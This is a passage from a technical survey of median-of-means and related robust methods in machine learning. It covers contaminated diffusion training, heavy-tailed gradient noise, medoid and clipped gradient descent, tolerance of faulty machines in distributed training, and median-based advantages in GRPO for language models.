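where θ contains the model's parameters and the matrix Γ and vector g are averages over the data. Schwank and colleagues replace both averages with the geometric median of block means. Taking the median of each entry separately would not do, because the resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues, and then the loss has no minimum. The geometric median avoids this because it is always a weighted average of the block means.

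We can't do the same for a diffusion network, since its loss is not a quadratic function of its weights. The median-block algorithm could still run, but an example's loss also depends on how much noise the procedure adds to it. The blocks' losses would therefore differ even with no bad images, and a fair comparison would probably need the same mix of noise levels in every block.

Researchers have tried simpler remedies. *RDDPM* (2025) uses either the Huber loss or a trimmed loss that drops the examples with the largest errors in each batch. In *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, Li and Dong (2026) multiply each example's gradient by a weight such as e^(−m/4), where m is its scaled squared error. When they damaged 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images, ordinary training averaged an FID of 93.0 over three runs, and their best weighting averaged 77.5. The standard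 deviations were about 30 and 20, so three runs are too few to be sure of the difference.

Li and Dong also report a much better score than the Huber loss, 55.1 against 94.0, but from a single random seed. Their method seems to have done unusually well on that seed, since its other two runs must have averaged about 89 to give the overall 77.5. They do not prove how many outliers the method can withstand, and they warn that on clean or mildly contaminated data the weights may discard useful examples. Rare modes are again the most likely to suffer, because a network makes its largest errors on images unlike most it has seen.

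## Can it steady the gradients in stochastic and distributed training?

Median-block methods pick a block by its loss and train on it. Another option is to keep the loss unchanged and make every gradient robust. Each step of gradient descent requires only the gradient of the expected loss at the current weights, which is a mean vector, so we can estimate it like any other mean.

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient of the training loss from a *mini-batch*, a small random sample of the data. It computes the average gradient g over the mini-batch and changes the weights w to w − ηg, where η is the step size. To make this robust, we split the mini-batch into K blocks of m examples, compute the average gradient in each block, and replace g with some kind of median of these K *block gradients*. Unlike DeepMoM, this requires only one network. Chatterjee and Zielinski's ImageNet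 experiment used this method with three blocks.

In the earlier example of ten points with one wrong response, this change also removes the bad local minimum. A block's gradient is positive when the current slope is above that block's best slope and negative when it is below, so the median of the five gradients is zero only at the median of the five best slopes, 2.10. At a starting slope of 15, four of the five gradients are positive, so descent lowers the slope past 11.94 and stops at 2.10, the min-max estimate.

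### Is gradient noise heavy-tailed?

On clean data, a robust gradient is worth using only if the *gradient noise* is heavy-tailed. Gradient noise is the difference between a gradient computed on a few data points and the gradient of the expected loss, and researchers disagree about how often it is heavy-tailed.

*A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fitted α-stable distributions to stochastic gradient noise. An index of 2, the maximum, gives the normal distribution, and any lower index means infinite variance. The noise looked heavy-tailed in every configuration tested, and larger mini-batches hardly changed the index.

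*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) argues that this method assumes what it should test, because fitting an α-stable distribution presupposes infinite variance unless α = 2. The paper argues that the variance is finite and that the noise looks normal once the mini-batch is large enough. At least for a fixed training set, the variance must be finite, because there are only finitely many gradients to draw from at any given weights. Infinite variance can then only be a model of how the noise behaves over a wide but limited range.

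*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) estimated the tails from the largest 1% of the noise values on three image tasks. If the chance of a value above u falls like u^(−a), the variance is infinite when a is below 2. The estimates of a were mostly above 10 and almost never below 2, so these tails were much lighter than the 2019 analysis suggests.

The case is stronger for language models. A few words are very common and most are rare, so some gradients depend on words that rarely appear in the training data. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models and found that the gradient noise fit well with a model in which the variance may be infinite and the noise grows with the gradient. But they estimated the tails with the 2019 method, so the same objection applies. They also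 note that gradient noise in image tasks is usually more concentrated.

### Three ways to combine block gradients

A median can have finite variance even when the block gradients don't. Suppose the chance that a block gradient errs by more than u falls like u^(−p), with p between 1 and 2, so its variance is infinite. The median of three numbers errs by more than u only if at least two of them do. The chance of that falls like u^(−2p), which is fast enough for a finite variance.

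For vectors, the simplest choice is the median of each coordinate. Sorting K values for each of the network's d weights takes on the order of dK log K operations. The geometric median treats the gradient as a single vector, but it requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

Puchkin, Gorbunov and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Heavy-Tailed Noise Barrier in Stochastic Optimization Problems*, use a smoothed median-of-means. They add a little normal noise to each block gradient, take the median of each coordinate and clip the result, shortening it if it is too long. They add the noise because their proof needs a smooth density.

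The theory divides the noise distribution into a symmetric part and a lopsided remainder. The symmetric part can be as heavy-tailed as a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. Averaging Cauchy noise doesn't reduce it, but the median still works because large errors are equally likely in both directions. The remainder must have a finite second moment, and averaging within blocks shrinks the bias it causes in proportion to 1/m.

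For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, the error after T steps is then of order T^(−1/2), up to logarithms. If the noise is symmetric, it is of order T^(−1). If the noise is only assumed to have a finite moment of order p, the best possible order is T^(−2(p−1)/p), which is slower than T^(−1/2) when p is below 4/3. These theorems assume convex losses, so they don't apply to neural networks.

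### The medoid method

Vukovic and Jakovetic (2026), in *Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise*, avoid the optimisation problem by choosing one of the block gradients. The *medoid* of a set of vectors is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Each step goes like this:

1. Draw a mini-batch and split it into K blocks of m examples.
2. Compute the K block gradients.
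3. For each one, add up its distances to all the others.
4. Take the gradient step with the block gradient whose sum is smallest.

Vukovic and Jakovetic prove that if the noise is symmetric and has a finite moment of some order p above 1, the medoid has finite variance even if the noise doesn't. Five blocks are enough for every such p, and three are enough for p above 4/3.

The limit of 4/3 seems to come from the proof. If the medoid of three block gradients has error u, then by the triangle inequality at least one of the other two has error at least u/3. The blocks are independent, so the probability of two such errors falls like u^(−2p), and three blocks are enough for every p above 1.

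Let F be the expected loss, F\* its lower limit, and L a bound on how fast its gradient changes. If B bounds the medoid's mean squared error and η is at most 1/(2L), the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T steps, has expected value at most

2(F(w₀) − F\*)/(ηT) + 2LηB.

With η proportional to 1/√T, both terms shrink like 1/√T, the usual rate of SGD under finite variance. F need not be convex. Without symmetry, the best possible exponent is (2p − 2)/(3p − 2) instead of 1/2. Halving the bound then takes 5.7 times as many steps at p = 1.5 and about 90 times as many at p = 1.1, compared with 4 times for the medoid.

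The constant in B is very large. With five blocks, p = 1.5 and the paper's suggested settings for unknown p, √B is about 1.3 million times σ/m^(1/3), where σ now measures the moment of order p. Settings tuned to p = 1.5 bring the factor below 2,000, which is still far too large for predicting anything about a training run.

### What the experiments show

In a simulation with 400 parameters and noise of infinite variance, 5,000 steps took 1.33 seconds with the medoid, 1.43 with the coordinate-wise median, and between 1.64 and 1.96 with an approximate geometric median. The more interesting test trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps with mini-batches of 256 images. The table shows averages over five runs:

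| Method | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medoid, 3 blocks | 81.4% | 0.013 | 5,780 s |
| SGD, clipped at length 5 | 77.2% | 0.00005 | 2,691 s |
| SGD | 77.1% | 0.00005 | 2,687 s |
| Coordinate-wise median, 3 blocks | 76.7% | 0.00007 | 6,585 s |
| SGD, clipped at length 2 | 72.8% | 0.002 | 2,694 s |
| Medoid, 3 blocks, clipped at length 2 | 71.9% | 0.17 | 5,772 s |

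A gain of four percentage points is large compared with the variation between runs, about half a point. Vukovic and Jakovetic attribute the gain to ignoring the most extreme gradients, which come from the hardest images. But the coordinate-wise median also limits extreme gradients, and it did no better than plain SGD.

Smaller effective batches could explain both results. The medoid takes its gradient from a single block of about 85 images. In a network with millions of weights, the three block gradients are all about equally far from the true gradient, so choosing one leaves nearly three times the variance of the full average. With roughly normal noise, the coordinate-wise median has only about 1.35 times the variance of the full average. As with DeepMoM's small blocks, noisier steps may keep the network from memorising its training data. The training losses fit this explanation, since no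 method with a training loss below 0.001 had a test accuracy above 77.2%. The comparison doesn't include plain SGD on mini-batches of 85, which would show whether the explanation is right and need only a third of the gradient computations.

All the methods also used the same step size, 0.1. Clipping at length 2 shortens many steps, so a fair test would have retuned the step size. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the medoid compares with well-tuned clipping.

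### How bias from skewed noise adds up

Symmetry of the noise matters more in training than in estimating a single mean, because skewed noise makes a median of block gradients slightly off in the same direction at every step. If the noise is symmetric, any set of noise vectors is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. The two sets give the medoid opposite errors, so its errors average to zero.

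If one gradient coordinate has exponential noise with standard deviation σ, the median of the means of five blocks of 10 has a random error of about 0.17σ and a bias of about 0.024σ. Over T steps, the random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows like √T, while the total bias grows like T. The two are equal after about 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, the total bias is about 20 times the total random error.

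In practice the loss keeps the weights from drifting forever. They settle near a point where the true gradient cancels the bias instead of being zero. The plain average has no such bias. Larger blocks reduce the bias, which shrinks like 1/m for blocks of size m, but smaller steps and longer training don't.

Vukovic and Jakovetic offer two ways to handle gradient noise that isn't symmetric. One makes the noise symmetric by subtracting an independent noisy gradient measured at a fixed reference point. But this method must add back the exact gradient of the expected loss at that point, which is rarely available, and it requires the noise to have the same distribution at all weights.

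The other method makes the blocks larger at every step, with m = (t + 1)^s at step t. For s above p/(2(p − 1)), the average squared gradient then falls like 1/T even with skewed noise. Vukovic and Jakovetic describe this as faster than existing lower bounds, but it is faster only per step, because T steps use on the order of T^(s+1) gradients. As s approaches that threshold, the exponent of the rate per gradient approaches (2p − 2)/(3p − 2), which is the exponent of the best possible rate without symmetry. In their simulation with s = 2, about 200 steps took 13.2 million gradients.

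### Gradient clipping and other cheap remedies

*Gradient clipping* is the usual protection against heavy-tailed noise. If the average gradient is longer than a threshold λ, the algorithm shortens it to length λ and keeps its direction. This limits the length of the step, but one huge gradient in a mini-batch still determines its direction. A median of block gradients can recover a useful direction from the same mini-batch.

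| Method | Extra work per step | Gradients in memory | Settings to choose | Guarantee under infinite variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 1 | None | None in general; SGD can diverge |
| Clipping | Order d | 1 | λ | Best possible rate without symmetry |
| Smoothed median-of-means with clipping | Order dK log K | K | K, m, added noise, λ | Faster for convex losses and very heavy tails, if the lopsided part of the noise is light |
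| Medoid | Order dK² | K | K | Faster if the noise is symmetric |

For a network with a billion weights stored in four bytes each, one gradient takes 4 gigabytes and five block gradients take 20 gigabytes. The extra arithmetic is small compared with computing the gradients, yet the medoid took twice as long as SGD on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that a graphics processor handles one large batch more efficiently than several small ones.

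Clipping is harder to tune than the medoid, which works with five blocks whatever p is. In theory, the right clipping threshold depends on p, the noise level, the smoothness of the loss and the number of steps, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that a bad choice can hurt performance. But clipping has guarantees for skewed noise, because the threshold can grow with the length of training until the bias is negligible. It also gives better error bounds at high confidence. Puchkin and colleagues note that even with finite variance, the error bound of plain SGD grows like a power of 1/δ, while clipping reduces this to a power of log(1/δ). Median-of-means brings the same improvement to the estimate of a single mean.

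We can also combine the two. Clipping the medoid gives a high-probability guarantee at the faster rate, again for symmetric noise.

Another low-overhead remedy keeps only the sign of each coordinate. SignSGD maintains a running average of past gradients and moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that average, so even a very large gradient can't move a weight further. Yu and colleagues prove that such methods converge at the best possible rate for noise with a finite moment of order p, without assuming symmetry. In their language-model experiments, two related optimisers, Lion and Muon, were 1.07 and 1.32 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. These results don't prove that heavy tails are the reason for the speedup, but they make it harder to justify a method that has to store several block gradients.

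### Faulty machines

In distributed training, many machines compute gradients on their own data and a central server averages them. One machine can move the model anywhere by sending a large enough wrong vector. Robust gradients can help against this contamination even when the noise is normally distributed.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, apply median-of-means to the machines. Up to q of them may be faulty in each round. They may be different ones each time, and they may know everything and cooperate. In each round:

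1. The server sends the current model to all machines.
2. Each machine returns the average gradient over its own data.
3. The server arranges the machines in K groups and averages the gradients within each group.
4. It takes the geometric median of the K group averages and uses it for a gradient step.

The number of groups must be at least 2(1 + c)q for some fixed c > 0, and it can't exceed the number of machines. The method therefore tolerates any fixed fraction of faulty machines below one half. The margin c is needed because the error bound for the geometric median grows without limit as the share of spoiled groups approaches one half.

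After a number of rounds proportional to log n, the error of the d model parameters is at most of order

max(√(dq/n), √(d/n)),

where n is the total number of data points. Without faults, √(d/n) is the best possible order. The extra √q arises because with K proportional to q, each group average uses only about n/q data points. For example, suppose 100 machines hold 10,000 examples each and the model has 1,000 parameters. With 5 faulty machines, the server could form 20 groups of 5, at least 15 of which contain no faulty machine. Leaving out constants, the error is 0.07, compared with 0.03 without faults. If every machine formed its own group, the same argument would give 0.32.

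The proof needs a uniform bound, because a faulty machine's message changes the model at which every machine computes the next gradient. It also assumes a strongly convex expected loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

Instead of the geometric median, the server can use Krum, a 2017 rule from Blanchard and colleagues that keeps the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours. The 2026 medoid analysis also applies here, because its key lemma involves only distances and holds for any set of vectors. If fewer than a quarter of 20 group averages are farther than r from the true gradient, the medoid is within 5.3r of it. By Minsker's lemma, the geometric median is within 1.06r, so the medoid is simpler but has a worse guarantee. In the distributed version of SignSGD, each machine sends only the signs of its gradient, and the server takes a majority vote on each coordinate. This vote is the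 median of the signs, and sending signs takes one bit per weight instead of 32.

### When machines hold different data

Chen, Su and Xu assume that all machines draw their data from the same distribution, but different hospitals, phones or banks draw theirs from different distributions. Their gradients therefore differ however much data each one has, and the median can be wrong even when no machine is faulty. Suppose that in one coordinate the gradient is 0 at 60 hospitals and 1 at 40. The average is 0.4 but the median is 0, so the gradients from the 40 hospitals have no effect on the update in that coordinate.

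Grouping at random helps. With groups of five, the most common group average is 0.4, and the median is also 0.4. Larger groups bring the averages of groups without faulty machines closer together, but each faulty machine then corrupts a larger share of the data. Tolerating q faulty machines still requires more than 2q groups.

Some of the error is unavoidable, for the same reason as with contaminated data points. If 10 of 100 hospitals send an unusual gradient v and the others send 0, the gradients alone don't show whether those 10 have unusual patients or faulty machines. The right answer is v/10 if the patients are unusual and 0 if the machines are faulty, so any rule is off by at least v/20 in one of these cases. More data per hospital doesn't reduce this error, but outside information, such as an audit of the 10 hospitals, might.

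### Fixed points and functions without gradients

Work from 2026 also applies median-of-means to problems related to gradient descent. A *fixed point* of an operator T is a point x with T(x) = x. For example, the long-run values of all states in reinforcement learning form a fixed point. Diakonikolas looks for a fixed point when T never moves two points farther apart and each evaluation of T has noise with finite variance.

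A fresh median-of-means at every step would require a lot of computation, so the algorithm calculates one only at the start of each stage. In between, it estimates how much T changes from one step to the next and adds up the changes. If T multiplies distances by at most c, with c ≤ 1, the true change can't be larger than c times the length of the step, so the algorithm clips each estimated change at that length. This avoids the usual difficulty of choosing a threshold, because the threshold depends on T and not on the unknown noise.

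To get ‖T(x) − x‖ below r, the algorithm needs on the order of r^(−5) or (1 − c)^(−3) r^(−2) evaluations, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 10 billion and 10 million for r = 0.01 and c = 0.9. The number of evaluations grows only with powers of log(1/δ), whereas for the closest earlier methods it grew like a power of 1/δ.

In derivative-free optimisation, Liu and Roberts also study evaluations that sometimes fail without warning, using experiments in which an evaluation returned the correct value with probability 80% and −10,000 otherwise. If the correct value is 0, the plain median of many evaluations is almost certainly 0, while the median-of-means estimates the mean, which is −2,000. That shift alone wouldn't move the function's lowest point, but with five evaluations per block, the estimates jump in steps of 2,000. The plain median did much better when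 the number of evaluations per point was fixed, though it could lose this advantage when the algorithm adjusted that number as it ran.

Other methods apply medians to gradients estimated from function values. *Median Clipping for Zeroth-order Non-Smooth Convex Optimization and Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2024) combines medians with clipping for symmetric noise. Liu and Roberts also describe PRISM-ZO, a method by Ma, Li and Zhang that uses median-of-means or a Huber-type average for optimisation on curved spaces.

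### Medians of single rewards in language-model training

Some methods for training language models use a median but don't divide the data into blocks, so they aren't median-of-means. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes G answers to the same prompt and a program gives each a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

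With only a few answers, an unusually good one can raise the mean so much that a decent answer gets a negative advantage. Kim (2026) found in *MC-GRPO* that such sign errors are most common with two or four answers. When Kim deliberately reversed 5% of the signs, accuracy fell by about four percentage points. MC-GRPO therefore generates an extra answer, subtracts the median reward, and divides by the median distance from that median. The answer with the median reward has an advantage of zero, so the algorithm leaves it out of the update.

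The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The control also generates an extra answer, but it keeps the mean and drops the answer with the smallest advantage.

| Answers used per prompt | GRPO | Control | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

(For two answers, Kim's tables disagree on whether MC-GRPO generated one extra answer or two.)

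MC-GRPO with two answers also beat ordinary GRPO with four, so the extra answer doesn't explain the gain. It took 1,521 seconds instead of 2,383. With two answers, it gained 1.4 to 4.6 points on four other combinations of model and data set. The gains on two harder competitions are less convincing. On AIME 2024, for example, the increase from 16.7% to 23.3% is two more problems out of 30.

The control doesn't separate the effect of the median from that of the new divisor, which can be close to zero when rewards take only two values. In a group of three with rewards 2, 0 and 0, the median is 0 and so is the median distance from it. The formula then divides by a tiny constant added only to prevent division by zero, so the correct answer gets an enormous advantage and both wrong ones get zero. Likewise, in any odd-sized group with two reward values, only the minority answers get a nonzero advantage.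 Partial credit or a separate reward for formatting can break these ties, but part of the gain may come from changing which answers the model learns from. Kim tested the method only on automatically checked mathematics and leaves open whether it helps with noisier rewards, such as human preferences.

*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a median from a limit on policy updates, not from a need to resist outliers. If an update may change the probability of each action by at most 10%, it gains the most expected reward by raising the probabilities of the best actions by 10% and lowering the rest by 10%. The probabilities must add up to one, so the raised and lowered actions must have the same total probability, which puts the dividing line at the median value. The median is itself the correct target here, so a more accurate estimate of the mean would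 not improve the rule.
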